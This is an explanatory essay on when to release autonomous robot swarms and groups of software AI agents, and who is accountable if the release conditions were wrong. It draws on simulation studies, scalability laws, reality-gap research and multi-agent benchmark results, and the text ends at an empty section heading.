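# When to release an autonomous swarm, and who answers if the conditions were wrong

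## What a swarm is, and what its release commits people to

A swarm is a group of agents (robots, drones or software) whose joint behaviour comes largely from how they interact, and much less from step-by-step human commands. *Human Interaction with Robot Swarms* (Kolling, Walker and colleagues, 2015), a survey of the field, distinguishes swarms from other multi-robot systems by how they plan. An ordinary team of robots has explicit goals and makes individual and group plans. The robots in a swarm follow local rules that respond to their own state, their surroundings and their neighbours, and nobody writes down the behaviour of the whole group.

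The members of a swarm coordinate among themselves, so people make fewer decisions while it is working. This gives more weight to the initial decision to release it at a particular place and time, within particular limits. The questions are then which conditions justify release, and who is accountable for the harm if those conditions were not met.

### A robot colony that looks for a site

Honeybees that have left their hive must agree on a new nest. Crandall, Anderson and colleagues (2017), in *Human-Swarm Interaction as Shared Control*, simulated a colony of robots that does the same job, and Ashcraft, Goodrich and Crandall (2019), in *Moderating Operator Influence in Human-Swarm Systems*, developed it further. Several candidate sites lie around a central hub, each with a quality score, and the colony has to settle on the best one. The robots are simple, with short-range communication and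 no live satellite positioning. At any moment each robot is in one of seven states:

- **Explore.** The robot leaves the hub and travels at constant speed in a direction that shifts at random. If it comes upon a site, it begins to assess.
- **Assess.** It measures the quality of the site and flies back to the hub.
- **Dance.** At the hub it advertises the site to robots nearby, for a time proportional to the site's quality, and then returns to assess the site again. It repeats this more often for a better site.
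- **Rest.** When it has finished dancing, it waits at the hub.
- **Observe.** It moves about the hub looking for dancers. If it meets one, it goes to assess the advertised site; if it meets none for long enough, it usually goes exploring.
- **Pipe.** This state holds the quorum rule. A robot at a site counts the other robots there, and if the number exceeds a threshold it flies home and signals that the colony should prepare to move. It no longer rechecks the site.
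- **Commit.** After a set time, once the robot senses that all its neighbours are piping too, it moves to the chosen site, which becomes the new hub.

No robot has to compare two sites, because the swarm compares them through the number of robots dancing for each. Robots dance longer for a good site and return to it more often, so more observers meet one of them, assess the site and start to dance too. Real colonies work in much the same way. According to *How Approaches to Animal Swarm Intelligence Can Improve the Study of Collective Intelligence in Human Teams*, most bees in the hive never visit any candidate site, and most of those that do visit only one.

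*Psychophysical Laws and the Superorganism* gives the bees' version as an equation. Let xᵢ be the share of scouts committed to site i, and xᵤ the share committed to none. Then

dxᵢ/dt = γᵢxᵤ − αᵢxᵢ + ρᵢxᵤxᵢ − Σⱼ βⱼᵢxⱼxᵢ

The first term adds scouts that find the site by themselves, the second removes those that lose interest, the third adds recruits, and the fourth removes scouts that have received "stop signals" from supporters of rival sites. The colony chooses a site once the scouts committed to it reach a quorum. The simulated robots have no stop signal, but they do recruit, and recruitment explains much of a colony's behavior. The third term grows with the number of scouts already committed, so a site's early lead tends to widen, whether it came from the site's quality or from luck.

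### Why the decision is hard to predict in a new place

None of the seven rules is an instruction to find the best site. Finding it is emergent behaviour, meaning group behaviour that arises from interactions between agents and that nobody can identify by reading one agent's program. Whether this behaviour appears depends on the ground as well as the rules.

Suppose a mediocre site lies close to the hub and an excellent one far behind it. Explorers turn back at the first site they meet, so the near site collects dancers early and may reach its quorum before any robot has seen the far one. Or suppose a ditch lies in front of the excellent site. A robot that falls in never returns to dance, and the other robots learn nothing from its absence. In both cases the colony chooses badly even though every robot follows its program correctly. Crandall and colleagues found that the same program usually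 chose well in some simulated landscapes and seldom in others. Small changes to the individual robot can matter just as much. When the team made explorers hold a straighter course, the robots got farther from the hub and found better sites, which few people would have predicted from the rule alone.

Ashcraft and colleagues write that a designer tunes a swarm under assumptions "which will most likely be broken at various times during deployment". Some of those assumptions are never written down. The simulated landscapes, for example, included traps that destroyed robots, which violated an implicit assumption that the ground was safe.

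### Release, release conditions and the operational design domain

Release is the decision to set a swarm going, which commits people to behaviour they will steer little or not at all. Release conditions are the stated facts about the task, place, time, environment, swarm and permissions that must hold before anyone releases the swarm. For the robot colony, they might require that every plausible site is within the robots' range, that no ditch crosses the field, that at least fifty robots are working, and that the landowner has agreed.

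Many of these facts come from the designer. Engineers of automated vehicles use the term operational design domain (ODD) for the conditions in which the designer says a system is meant to work, and the idea also applies to swarms. *AERoS* (Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues, 2023), a proposed process for assuring the safety of swarms, gives an example for a group of robots that store and fetch coats at public events. The swarm should perform as required with up to four objects per square metre (boxes and robots together), on a dry, smooth floor that slopes no more than 20 degrees and has no step higher than half a centimetre. It should operate only where people carry devices that let the robots locate them.

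These limits are valuable because they are specific enough to check with a tape measure and a spirit level, but the evidence for them is limited. A safety engineer reviewed the requirements, and the team then tested them in a simulated copy of a laboratory space measuring four metres by four, although the intended events have between 50 and 10,000 guests. The simulation left out one requirement, about the devices people carry.

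An ODD describes a product once, for every customer, while release conditions apply to a single occasion, such as tonight in this cloakroom, with these robots and this crowd. A floor can satisfy the ODD on an evening when the venue hasn't given permission or half the guests have left their devices at home.

### Steered, supervised or only released

How much the conditions at release matter depends on what people can still do afterwards. An operator steers a swarm by continuously shaping its movement, for instance by driving one robot that the others follow. Kolling and colleagues point out that this usually needs a fast connection and a picture of the swarm that the operator can interpret. An operator supervises a swarm when the robots run by themselves and the operator steps in occasionally, for instance to switch the group from spreading out to gathering, or to place a virtual beacon that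 attracts exploring robots. A swarm counts as released only when nobody can usefully intervene, because the link is missing, events happen too quickly or the operator cannot see what is happening.

Steering scales badly. If each robot needs its own share of attention, the operator's effort grows in proportion to the number of robots, or faster if the robots also get in one another's way. An operator who can treat the swarm as a single thing spends roughly the same effort on a thousand robots as on ten. This is a main reason for building swarms, and it depends on not steering the robots.

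Intervening can also do harm. Some swarms need time to settle after a command, and operators who issue the next one too soon can break the group apart. Kolling and colleagues call the benefit of waiting "neglect benevolence". Crandall and colleagues add that an operator with wide powers and wrong information becomes a single point of failure, which undermines the main attraction of a swarm. Human help can still be valuable, particularly when the operator knows something that the robots' sensors cannot detect. The right amount of supervision therefore depends on the swarm and on the operator's information.

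A swarm can also shift between the three modes during a mission. Kolling and colleagues describe a swarm of ocean robots whose operators could exchange data with it only when the robots surfaced. Between surfacings, a supervised swarm was effectively a released one. A broken radio link would have the same effect on a supervised swarm of drones.

When people release a swarm without directing it afterwards, they have to exercise their control before release. Longo (2026), in *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, a study of drone swarms in disaster response, argues that meaningful human control requires people and institutions to control the mission's purpose, its operating boundaries and the morally significant judgements, and to intervene where feasible, but not to direct every movement. If they cannot intervene, most of their remaining control lies in choosing the purpose and boundaries. This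 applies most strongly to weapons. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) holds that users must assess in advance every strike a system could make, across the whole area and period in which it is active.

### Three parties and what each of them knows

Ashcraft and colleagues name three possibly overlapping parties to a deployment. The designer builds the swarm and its control software. The operator interacts with the swarm during deployment and usually also releases it. The "Problem Holder" defines the purpose, pays the designer and most likely employs the operator. When the Problem Holder is a company, a fire service or an army, "deploying organisation" is a plainer name.

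At release, these parties typically know different things. The designer knows the rules, the tests and at least some of the assumptions behind them, but is seldom on site and by then can influence the outcome only through the existing software and manual. The operator can see the field, the weather and the time, and often has the last chance to refuse, but may not know which of these conditions the rules depend on. The deploying organisation knows why the job matters and what the consequences of a delay would be. It chose the product, the training and the schedule, so it largely determines how free the operator is to refuse.

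In the ditch example, the operator may know about the ditch but not that the robots cannot detect it, while the designer may know about that limitation but not that this field has a ditch. A written condition ("no open ditches within range") connects what they each know, provided that the designer thought to write it and the organisation gave the operator time to look.

A swarm's operator may not be the person who decides to release it. In Longo's division of roles, the operator watches the swarm and judges when to intervene, while a mission commander sets the acceptable risk and authorises deployment.

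### Causing harm, explaining it, deserving blame and paying for it

"Who is responsible?" can mean several things, and people who argue about an accident often have different ones in mind.

| Sense | The question it asks | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Causal responsibility | Did this party help to bring the harm about? | An act or omission that was a necessary part of some set of conditions sufficient for the harm |
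| Accountability | Does this party have to explain what it did? | A choice or a position for which others can fairly demand reasons |
| Blame | Does this party deserve reproach? | A causal contribution, a real choice, foreseeable consequences, and a failure to meet a duty or a standard of care |
| Legal liability | Must this party pay, or face punishment? | Whatever the relevant law requires; for negligence, a duty of care, a breach of it, and harm that the breach caused and that falls within the scope of the duty |

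Most of these conditions come from *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023), though its vocabulary differs on one point. The paper uses "moral accountability" to mean deserving blame, whereas in everyday speech an accountable person is one who has to explain. It uses "attributability" for the earlier stage at which it is reasonable to ask someone for reasons.

Suppose a robot swerves at the edge of the ditch and injures a walker. The operator's decision to release, the designer's failure to warn about ditches and the organisation's refusal to postpone may all be causes. Blame is narrower than causation. If the manual gave no hint of the problem, the operator could hardly have foreseen it, though the designer perhaps could. All three may still have to explain themselves, including any who deserve no blame. Liability has its own rules. Porter and colleagues treat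 a causal contribution as necessary for it, but *What's my role?* (2024) observes that a party can be vicariously responsible without one, as when an employer pays for an employee's negligence. The inquiry excludes the robots themselves, because no legal system treats an AI system as a person and few philosophers regard one as a moral agent.

Blame also depends on what someone's job was. Porter and colleagues call the tasks and duties attached to a position "role-responsibility", and they ask that each one be clear, suited to its context, achievable with the support available and compatible with the person's other duties. An instruction to "make sure conditions are safe", given to an operator with no list, no instruments and a fixed starting time, fails at least three of those tests. Badly assigned duties can lead to a responsibility gap, a harm for which no person meets the usual conditions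 for being held responsible.

### Drone shows and software agents

The robot colony is a self-organising swarm because its group behaviour arises while it runs. A drone light show usually works differently. Designers compute a flight path for every aircraft in advance, the crew loads the paths before take-off, and the drones need not react to one another. Such a show is not a swarm under Longo's definition, which requires decentralised coordination. Releasing it still raises the same question, because the crew starts hundreds of aircraft on a plan that depends on a certain wind, a reliable positioning signal and clear ground underneath, and nobody can fly them one by one if one of these conditions fails. The intended behaviour of a show is known to the centimetre, and surprises come from faults and the surroundings, whereas a self-organising swarm can also surprise people when every part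 is working.

In a group of software agents, AI models exchange messages and divide up work. Porter and colleagues note that language models with access to tools can pursue complex goals independently over long periods. Such a group operates among files, accounts, websites and other programs, so its release conditions cover permissions, spending limits and network access rather than the slopes and wet floors that matter for a robot. Its rules are also harder to inspect. Anyone can draw the robot colony's seven states on paper, but an AI model acquires its behaviour in training, so its designer has no complete set of instructions to give the operator. Whoever starts the group accepts in advance whatever its members do with their access until someone notices and stops them.

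## Measuring where a robot swarm works and where it fails

Before anyone can write release conditions for a robot swarm, someone has to find out where it works. Reading the program won't settle this, so people run the swarm many times in many places and record what happens. The results can be drawn as a map whose axes are features of the surroundings or of the swarm, such as the distance to the best site or the number of robots. Each point shows how well the swarm performed under those conditions. The edges of the region where the swarm performs well deserve the most attention, because an operator could release it there in good faith and still get a bad result.

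### One program in ten landscapes

Crandall and colleagues made a small map of this kind for their site-finding colony. They first adjusted the program until the swarm tended to find the best site unaided. They then ran 100 simulated robots with no operator in ten environments, 30 times in each. Every environment had several candidate sites, obstacles, rough ground and traps. The table shows where the robots ended up on average, with the most favourable environment at the top.

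| Environment | At the best site (%) | Lost in traps (%) | At another site (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 99.5 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| 4 | 86.9 | 13.1 | 0.0 |
| 5 | 81.5 | 16.7 | 1.9 |
| 7 | 79.2 | 20.8 | 0.0 |
| 2 | 73.7 | 26.3 | 0.0 |
| 8 | 71.0 | 29.0 | 0.0 |
| 3 | 60.3 | 39.7 | 0.0 |
| 1 | 58.0 | 21.5 | 20.5 |
| 6 | 8.8 | 21.1 | 70.2 |
| 10 | 3.3 | 28.7 | 68.0 |

With the same robots and the same program, the share that committed to the best site ranged from 3.3% to 99.5% across the ten environments. The average, about 62%, would be of little use to an operator deciding whether to release the swarm in environment 10.

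The swarm failed in two ways. In environment 3, traps caught nearly 40% of the robots, though none settled at a wrong site. In environments 6 and 10, losses were unremarkable, but about 70% of the robots committed to an inferior site. Crandall and colleagues explain that both environments had an adequate site near the hub, while the best site was farther away, close to traps and obstacles. The near site therefore gained an early lead, which recruitment then increased.

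How much either failure matters depends on the job. An organisation with cheap robots might accept the losses in environment 3. In environment 10 the swarm tended to pick the second-best site, which may be good enough for a temporary base but useless for finding a casualty. A release rule based on these figures therefore needs to use both columns.

The figures are also shares of robots, averaged over trials, so they don't show how often the swarm as a whole moved to the right place. The 58% in environment 1 could mean that the swarm split in every trial, or that it moved together to the right place in most trials and to the wrong place in the rest.

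### Changing one feature at a time

The ten environments differed in several ways at once, so it is hard to tell which feature hurt the swarm's performance. Ashcraft and colleagues therefore varied one feature at a time in similar simulated landscapes, again without an operator.

The team first varied the number of sites, running 100 simulations for each number. In each simulation, fifty robots had to choose among sites at equal distances from the hub, with qualities spread evenly between 0.01 and 0.9.

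| Sites | Runs that chose the best site | Average time to decide (time steps) |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 65% | 12,534 |
| 12 | 60% | 19,797 |
| 24 | 48% | 26,170 |
| 48 | 39% | 33,201 |

The fall from 65% to 39% was probably less serious than it looks. If the qualities were evenly spaced, the gap between the best site and the runner-up was about 0.18 with six sites and only 0.02 with 48, so a near miss sacrificed much less quality with 48 sites. The delay is a more serious problem, because decisions took more than two and a half times as long and real robots have limited battery life.

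The team next tested distance by placing 20 sites in a ring around the hub and then moving the best one 150% farther out. A swarm of 100 robots chose it 52% less often and took 49% longer to decide. In another test, lower-quality sites stood between the hub and the better ones, blocking explorers from reaching them. With these sites in the way, the swarm chose the best site in 55% of runs, compared with 95% without them, and took 26% longer to decide. Distance and blocking can each seriously harm performance on their own, which suggests that environments 6 and 10 would have been difficult even without their traps.

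Ashcraft and colleagues also tried six swarm sizes in two environments. Larger swarms picked the best site more often but more slowly, because they searched more thoroughly and needed more robots to agree before moving. An operator who adds robots to get a better decision therefore needs to check that there is time for a slower one.

All these landscapes stayed the same during a run, whereas real weather and crowds change. In *Improved Swarm Engineering*, Harwell and Gini (2020) propose ways to measure how a swarm handles such changes. They record its performance over time under ideal conditions, record it again while conditions vary, and calculate how far the second curve departs from a chosen target. The target for "adaptability" is steady performance whatever happens, while for "reactivity" it is performance that worsens and improves in proportion to the conditions. They have similar measures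 for noisy sensors and for a swarm that loses or gains robots during a run. These curves can show that a swarm stopped for ten windy minutes and made up the work later, which a total for the hour would hide.

### When extra robots get in the way

More robots helped the colony choose well, but the benefit has limits. Robots share floor space, doorways and radio channels, and adding robots to a fixed area raises their density (the number per unit of area). Kuckling, Luckey and colleagues (2023), in *Do We Run Large-scale Multi-Robot Systems on the Edge?*, note that almost all studies of average performance against density find that performance rises, peaks and then declines as density increases.

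The usual formula for such a curve comes from computing, as Hamann and Reina (2020), in *Scalability in Computing and Robotics*, explain. Gene Amdahl pointed out in 1967 that the part of a job which processors must do in sequence limits the gain from adding processors. In 1993 Neil Gunther added a cost for keeping them coordinated. The result is the universal scalability law:

S(N) = N / (1 + a(N − 1) + bN(N − 1))

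Here N is the number of robots and S(N) is their joint output, measured in multiples of what one robot achieves alone. The constant a stands for contention, the time that robots lose while they queue for something shared, such as a doorway. The constant b stands for the cost of coordination, which grows with the number of pairs of robots and therefore roughly with the square of N. If both constants are zero, a hundred robots do the work of a hundred. If only b is zero, output levels off at 1/a. If b is positive, output eventually falls. Setting the derivative of S to zero leaves 1 − a = bN², so the peak lies at

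N = √((1 − a)/b)

In an invented case with a = 0.02 and b = 0.0005, output peaks near 44 robots, which together do about 15.7 times the work of one robot. A hundred robots do about 12.6 times the work of one, slightly less than 20 robots would (12.7). The curve is fairly flat near the top, with 30 robots delivering about 95% of the maximum, so an operator who stays well below the peak gives up little output and gains a margin for error.

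The law describes the shape of a curve without explaining it. Hamann and Reina make this criticism themselves and offer a model in which robots switch between working alone, interacting and standing blocked. Somebody has to fit a and b to test results for each task and place. Comparing a swarm with a single robot also doesn't work for jobs that one robot can't do, such as pulling out a stick that takes two robots to move.

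Interference between robots can change how group size affects accuracy on a single task. *Optimal Scalability-Aware Allocation of Swarm Robots* (Atasoy Bingöl, Töpfer and colleagues, 2025) reports simulations of robots that drive over a floor of black and white tiles and vote on which colour is more common. When the robots were modelled as points without bodies, accuracy rose with group size. This matches Condorcet's jury theorem, which says that if each voter is independently right more than half the time, the majority vote of a larger group is more likely to be right. When the robots had bodies, a robot that met another had to turn on the spot until its way was clear, and it collected no samples while turning. Accuracy then rose up to roughly 10 to 15 robots and slowly declined in larger groups.

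The scalability law fitted these results well within the tested range, but the fitted curves fell to accuracies that the team considered implausibly low when extended beyond it. A curve from tests with 30 robots is therefore weak evidence about how 300 would perform.

Atasoy Bingöl and colleagues then asked how to divide a limited number of robots among several tasks when each task has its own curve. Their measure of success multiplies the performances on all the tasks, so a failure at one ruins the mission. The procedure is simple:

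1. Give every task one robot.
2. Work out, for each task, the proportional improvement that one more robot would bring.
3. Send the next robot to the task with the largest improvement, and repeat.
4. When no task would gain enough to justify another robot, leave the rest idle.

They prove that this procedure gives the best possible division as long as each further robot brings a smaller proportional gain than the one before. In an example with six tasks that all suffer from crowding, the procedure stopped at 322 robots and left any extras in the idle pool. In voting tasks without interference, a large swarm should send most of its robots to the hardest task, but a small one often does better by favouring the easier tasks, where a few robots make a difference. A plan that works for 150 robots can therefore be wrong for 30, even if someone scales every team down in proportion.

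The method suits a release decision because it fixes the teams before departure. It assumes that the planner knows every curve, that the robots are identical and that the tasks don't affect one another. The first assumption is the most demanding because knowing the curves requires the testing described in this section.

### Averages that hide a collapse

Operating a swarm at its peak also risks jamming it. Kuckling and colleagues simulated a planned warehouse in which thousands of self-driving clothes hangers move along rails, with 96 runs at each arrival rate. Throughput rose in step with arrivals up to about 10,000 an hour. Around that rate a few runs jammed, and at higher rates more did, until every run jammed. Between those two points, each run either worked at full capacity or almost stopped, so the average throughput matched hardly any of them.

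The same split appeared in two much smaller simulations. In one, robots pushed scattered objects together. They did best in groups of about six, and with ten or more robots, some runs succeeded and others failed. In the other, robots had to move as a group towards a light. They were fastest in groups of about 15, which was also the size at which some groups began to get stuck.

Kuckling and colleagues suspect that a system tuned for the highest average output may be running "on borrowed time", performing well for a long time before it suddenly jams. Their evidence comes from simulations and two mathematical models, and the warehouse simulation included no physics. Even so, the risk of a late jam means that a test should last at least as long as the real mission, and the tester should look at every run as well as the mean. The tester also needs enough runs, because a collapse that occurs in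 one run in twenty has about a one in five chance of never appearing in 30 trials.

Real robots get in each other's way before they start work. *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm* (Brown and Adams, 2023) studied a swarm built for field exercises run by DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. One person commanded its 183 vehicles, including 139 multi-rotor drones. Satellite positioning could be wrong by up to five metres, so the team kept the vehicles five metres apart in the launch zone. At that spacing, 183 vehicles on a square grid would need about 4,600 square metres, and DARPA deliberately limited the space.

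A drone whose path was blocked had to hover while it planned a new one, draining a battery that lasted only 10 to 20 minutes. Drones with low batteries returned automatically, adding to the traffic over the launch zone. The safe number of drones may therefore depend more on where they take off and land than on the task.

### Open ground, obstacles and human operators

A person might be able to help a swarm in surroundings where it does badly. In *Human-Swarm Interaction* (2013), Kolling, Sycara and colleagues tested this with 32 operators, most of them students, and five algorithms that ran without human help. Pieces of information appeared at random places on a simulated map and lost value while no robot was collecting them. The swarm had five minutes to find as many as it could and relay them to a base through an unbroken chain of radio links. Some operators selected groups of robots and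 gave them orders such as "stop" or "come". Others placed beacons that changed the behaviour of any robot nearby.

The table gives the average percentage of the available information that swarms of 100 robots collected. In the simple algorithm, robots moved at random and approached any information they detected. In the advanced one, they also moved away from one another and from obstacles, and called their neighbours when they found information.

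| Map | Operators selecting robots | Operators placing beacons | Simple algorithm | Advanced algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 49.0 | 38.4 | 67.9 | 75.0 |
| Two rooms | 37.5 | 32.8 | 49.3 | 51.0 |
| Cluttered | 35.6 | 30.6 | 40.0 | 60.4 |
| Structured (rooms and corridors) | 35.4 | 30.3 | 30.0 | 40.0 |
| Cluttered and structured, unknown to the operator | 36.5 | 33.6 | 32.7 | 61.2 |

On the open map, every algorithm beat the operators. Even robots that wandered at random collected 64.3%, more than the average operator did. Obstacles narrowed the gap. From the open map to the structured one, the simple algorithm's score fell by more than half, while the score of operators who selected robots fell by a little over a quarter. On the three hardest maps, the operators and the simple algorithm did not differ significantly. Kolling and colleagues conclude that people adapt better to complex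 surroundings.

This is true of the drop in performance, but the advanced algorithm still had the higher score on every map. The comparison also favoured the algorithms because their designers had written them for this exact mission, while the operators had no command that made robots approach information automatically. An operator would have needed about 225 actions in five minutes to imitate the simple algorithm with beacons.

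Skill also mattered. One experienced operator, who had helped build the system, collected 60% on the structured map with 100 robots, well above any of the algorithms' averages. This was one person on one run, so it shows only what is possible. The experiment suggests that having an operator watch a released swarm is a weak remedy for a poor match between the swarm and its surroundings, unless tests with that kind of operator in that kind of place have shown a benefit.

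### From simulation to hardware

Nearly all the figures so far come from simulations, which is typical of the field. In *Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification*, Phillips, Tran and Bradley (2026) surveyed 330 research papers on swarms and found that only 8% included any outdoor experiment and only 1% tested more than three drones outdoors.

In their own project, they tested a published collision-avoidance method on eight small drones. Each drone calculates a box that contains every position it could reach in the next four seconds and broadcasts it to the others. If two boxes overlap, the drones take avoiding action. On the real aircraft, the original code ran too slowly, and the radios were too unreliable for a central computer to do the checking. After the team reworked the method, a check took about half a second, most of it spent on the broadcast.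 The drones avoided all collisions over 140 individual flights, including six by the whole swarm. The limiting factor was the shared radio, which a simulation with perfect communication would have left out.

*Physics-Informed Modeling and Control of Emergent Behaviors in Robot Swarms* (2026) lists other, more mundane differences that came with the move to real robots: changing light, hidden visual markers, badly calibrated cameras, uneven friction, noisy sensors, delayed messages and imprecise motors. The DARPA team's simulator gave two of its drone types typical battery lives of 22 and 30 minutes, while the real aircraft managed 10 to 20. Brown and Adams considered this close enough for a study of congestion, but the simulated battery lives would be a poor basis for a rule about how long the swarm can stay out.

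Researchers call the resulting difference in performance the reality gap. It varies between behaviours, so subtracting a fixed percentage from a simulated score can't correct for it. In *Generative adversarial imitation learning for robot swarms* (2026), most of the learned behaviours remained recognisable on real robots, and one mission went better than in simulation, but one program that should have spread the robots out gathered them together. In *Analytical Swarm Chemistry* (2025), real robots reproduced the simulated behaviours at the chosen settings, but milling was stable over a narrower range than in simulation. A release limit taken from the edge of the simulated range could therefore lie outside the real one.

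Some control programs trained in simulation do work on real swarms. *Communication-Free Collective Navigation for a Swarm of UAVs* (2026) reports that five drones using such a program flew outdoors among pillars and trees, in wind and changing light, without any collisions. This is good evidence that the program works for five drones of that type in similar surroundings.

A program that works on one physical robot may also fail on another, a problem that *Towards applied swarm robotics* (Kegeleirs and Birattari, 2025) calls the "deployment gap". The paper recommends that researchers routinely test whether a program still works on a different robot. An easier check is to run the program in a second simulation that differs from the one used to design it. A program that fails there is less likely to work on real robots, though passing doesn't guarantee that it will.

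Kegeleirs and Birattari also wrote, in June 2025, that nobody had yet reported a commercial or industrial deployment of a decentralised robot swarm, a definition that excludes drone shows. They blame a lack of affordable and capable robots, regulation, and a habit of assuming without checking that swarms are scalable and fault-tolerant. Laboratory swarms are usually dense, while many proposed uses, such as search and rescue, would spread robots thinly over a large area. Many real missions would therefore depend on the sparse end of the performance curve, where robots may rarely meet and experiments are fewest.

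### Untested combinations and adversaries

Even a perfect simulator would leave gaps, because conditions interact. *Anticipating Degradation* (2025) gives an example with simulated robots that collect resources. In open surroundings, a robot with a failing motor did little harm to the others. Faulty robots hindered the healthy ones much more in cramped surroundings, or where the robots had to maintain a chain of links to a fixed point. A team that tested failing motors only in open surroundings, and cramped surroundings only with healthy robots, would have missed this interaction.

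Testing every combination of conditions soon becomes impractical. Six conditions with three levels each produce 729 combinations, and 30 trials of each would take 21,870 runs. A computer can do that many for a simple model, but testers cannot do them with real drones. They have to choose the combinations that seem most likely or most dangerous, and only from conditions they have thought of. *Designing robot swarms* (Garzón Ramos and Hauert, 2024) argues that most design methods still treat a swarm as a closed system, where uncertainty comes mainly from the robots themselves. A swarm in the real world also meets people, animals and other machines, whose behaviour nobody can list in advance.

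Some of those people may be hostile. Kegeleirs and Birattari warn that attackers could slip a false robot into a swarm or capture a real one for its data, and that field-tested defences are still lacking. Some methods protect a group decision from malicious members, but *BayesCPF* (2025) describes them as computationally demanding, which is a problem for small, cheap robots.

An adversary also undermines the statistics. Thirty random trials estimate how often a swarm fails in randomly arranged fields, but someone who knew the colony's rules could deliberately create the conditions of environment 10 by placing a decoy site close to the hub.

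## Judging whether a task suits a group of software agents

A group of software agents can do worse than one agent working alone, even though software agents can't block a doorway as crowded robots do. Whether it does depends largely on the task, so anyone who plans to release a group needs to know which tasks suit groups.

### How a group divides and merges its work

Here, a software agent is a running language model with instructions, a record of what it has done so far, and tools such as web search or a command line. It works from its context, the text the model can take into account at once. When a group of agents takes on a job, a person, a program or one of the agents splits it into parts. Each agent works on its part in its own context, and a final step merges the results. The agents share what they learn by sending each other text. A message is usually shorter than the work behind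 it, so each agent tends to know less about the whole job than a single agent doing all of it would.

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared a single agent with four common arrangements:

- In an independent group, the agents exchange no messages, and a final step joins their answers together without comparing them or taking a vote.
- In a centralised group, a coordinating agent hands out the parts, reads what comes back and can ask for another round.
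- In a peer-to-peer group, every agent can write to every other, and they debate in rounds until they settle on an answer.
- In a hybrid group, a coordinator directs the work and the agents can also write to one another.

The peer-to-peer group is most like a self-organising swarm of robots. A centralised group has a leader, but the leader is another AI model, so the people who release the group still don't direct its steps.

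### One agent against four kinds of group

Kim and colleagues tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks, in 260 combinations of model, task set and arrangement of agents. Newer models have since overtaken the strongest ones tested, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Every arrangement had the same tools, task prompts and total computing budget, so a group, typically of three working agents, had to share the budget that a single agent had to itself.

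The table shows the single agent's success rate and the relative change in that rate with two of the arrangements. In the first row, for example, the success rate rose from 34.9% to 63.1% with a coordinator, a relative increase of 80.8%.

| Task | Single agent's success (%) | Change in a centralised group (%) | Change in an independent group (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9 | +80.8 | +57 |
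| Web research | 31.8 | +0.2 | −35 |
| Office tasks | 62.9 | −1.2 | −11 |
| Fixing software faults | 52.2 | −3.1 | −14.9 |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4 | −19.2 | +1.7 |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft | 56.8 | −50.3 | −70.0 |

Peer-to-peer groups did best on web research (+9.2%) and office tasks (+5.6%). The average change across all groups and tasks was −0.3%, despite the large gain in finance and the large loss in crafting.

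The agents' records show why those two tasks had such different results. In the finance tasks, one agent could study regulatory news about a company while a second read its official filings and a third assessed its operations, and none had to wait for the others. In the crafting tasks, each step changes the materials available for the next. An agent working alone looked up the recipe, moved the materials into place and crafted the object. Centralised groups split the recipe, the inventory and the crafting among three agents, although a recipe takes one step to look up and every agent can see the inventory. Their messages used up budget that the crafting needed.

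Task difficulty alone doesn't explain when a coordinator helps. Adding one greatly improved results in financial analysis, worsened them in command-line tasks and barely changed them in web research, though a single agent succeeded about equally often at all three. The figures for command-line tasks and software faults are the least certain, because each combination was tested on only 20 tasks and a typical result could be off by 20 percentage points either way.

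Kim and colleagues also propose that once a single agent succeeds at more than about 45% of tasks, adding agents brings little or no benefit. They call this ceiling their most robust finding, but the statistic they cite for it shows only that tasks that are easier for one agent are also easier for groups. The term that represents the ceiling, which combines single-agent success with the number of agents, is no longer statistically significant (p = 0.105) once the analysis allows for the similarity of results within each task set. The 45% figure is a useful warning that a group may not help, but it isn't strong enough evidence to justify skipping a comparison between a group and a single agent.

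They then fitted an equation to predict success from the model's ability, the number of tools, the single agent's success and several measures of coordination. On combinations left out of the fitting, it explained about 37% of the variation in success and picked the best arrangement 87% of the time, against 20% for guessing, but these combinations came from the same six task sets. For each of three newer models doing web research, the equation predicted that a hybrid group would do best, with 56% success. Hybrid groups reached between 39% and 44%, and the best group was either centralised or peer-to-peer, with 48% to 50%. An organisation with a new model or a new kind of task therefore has to run its own comparison.

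### Equal budgets and damaged text

Many reported successes of agent groups come from comparisons in which the group used more computing than the single agent. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, removed this advantage by setting equal limits on "thinking tokens", the words and word fragments that a model produces while it reasons. They tested four models, five kinds of group and six token limits on questions that required linking several facts.

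At a budget of 1,000 tokens, the single agent answered 41.8% of questions correctly on average, and the best kind of group (two debaters and an agent that chose the final answer) answered 38.8%. At 10,000 tokens, the two were nearly equal, at 42.6% and 42.3%. The single agent came first or statistically tied for first at every budget except the smallest, 100 tokens, which was too little for useful reasoning in any arrangement.

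Tran and Kiela explain this with a result from information theory, the data processing inequality. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything that a single agent can read, and M the messages that a group produces from C. Then

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I, the mutual information, measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. A summary can't contain more information about the answer than the text it summarises. The argument assumes that the single agent makes full use of C. It also leaves out tools, with which a group might collect information that a single agent would never have reached.

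To test the assumption about full use, Tran and Kiela damaged the text given to one model and compared a single agent with a group that worked step by step. When they replaced 30% of the tokens with random ones, the single agent still did better. At 70%, the group did clearly better, and it also did better when they masked 70% of the tokens. Deleting tokens gave the group no such advantage, and when they added irrelevant sentences on similar topics, the single agent stayed ahead throughout. Few real documents have 70% of their words replaced at random. Ordinary clutter is more like the irrelevant sentences, so a messy archive is a weak reason to use a group.

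Results are more mixed when agents have tools. *MiroFlow* (Su, Xing and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a main agent delegates work such as web browsing to specialists. On GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants, a single agent scored 74.8% and the group 71.9%. The group did better on 200 questions that required persistent web searching (68.3% against 63.9%) and narrowly better on 200 hard academic questions (42.0% against 40.6%, or about three questions more). Su and colleagues suggest that GAIA's tasks are strongly sequential, so mistakes pass from one agent to the next. They did not test this by separating the sequential questions from the rest, but the explanation fits the losses in the crafting tasks.

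### Catching mistakes before they spread

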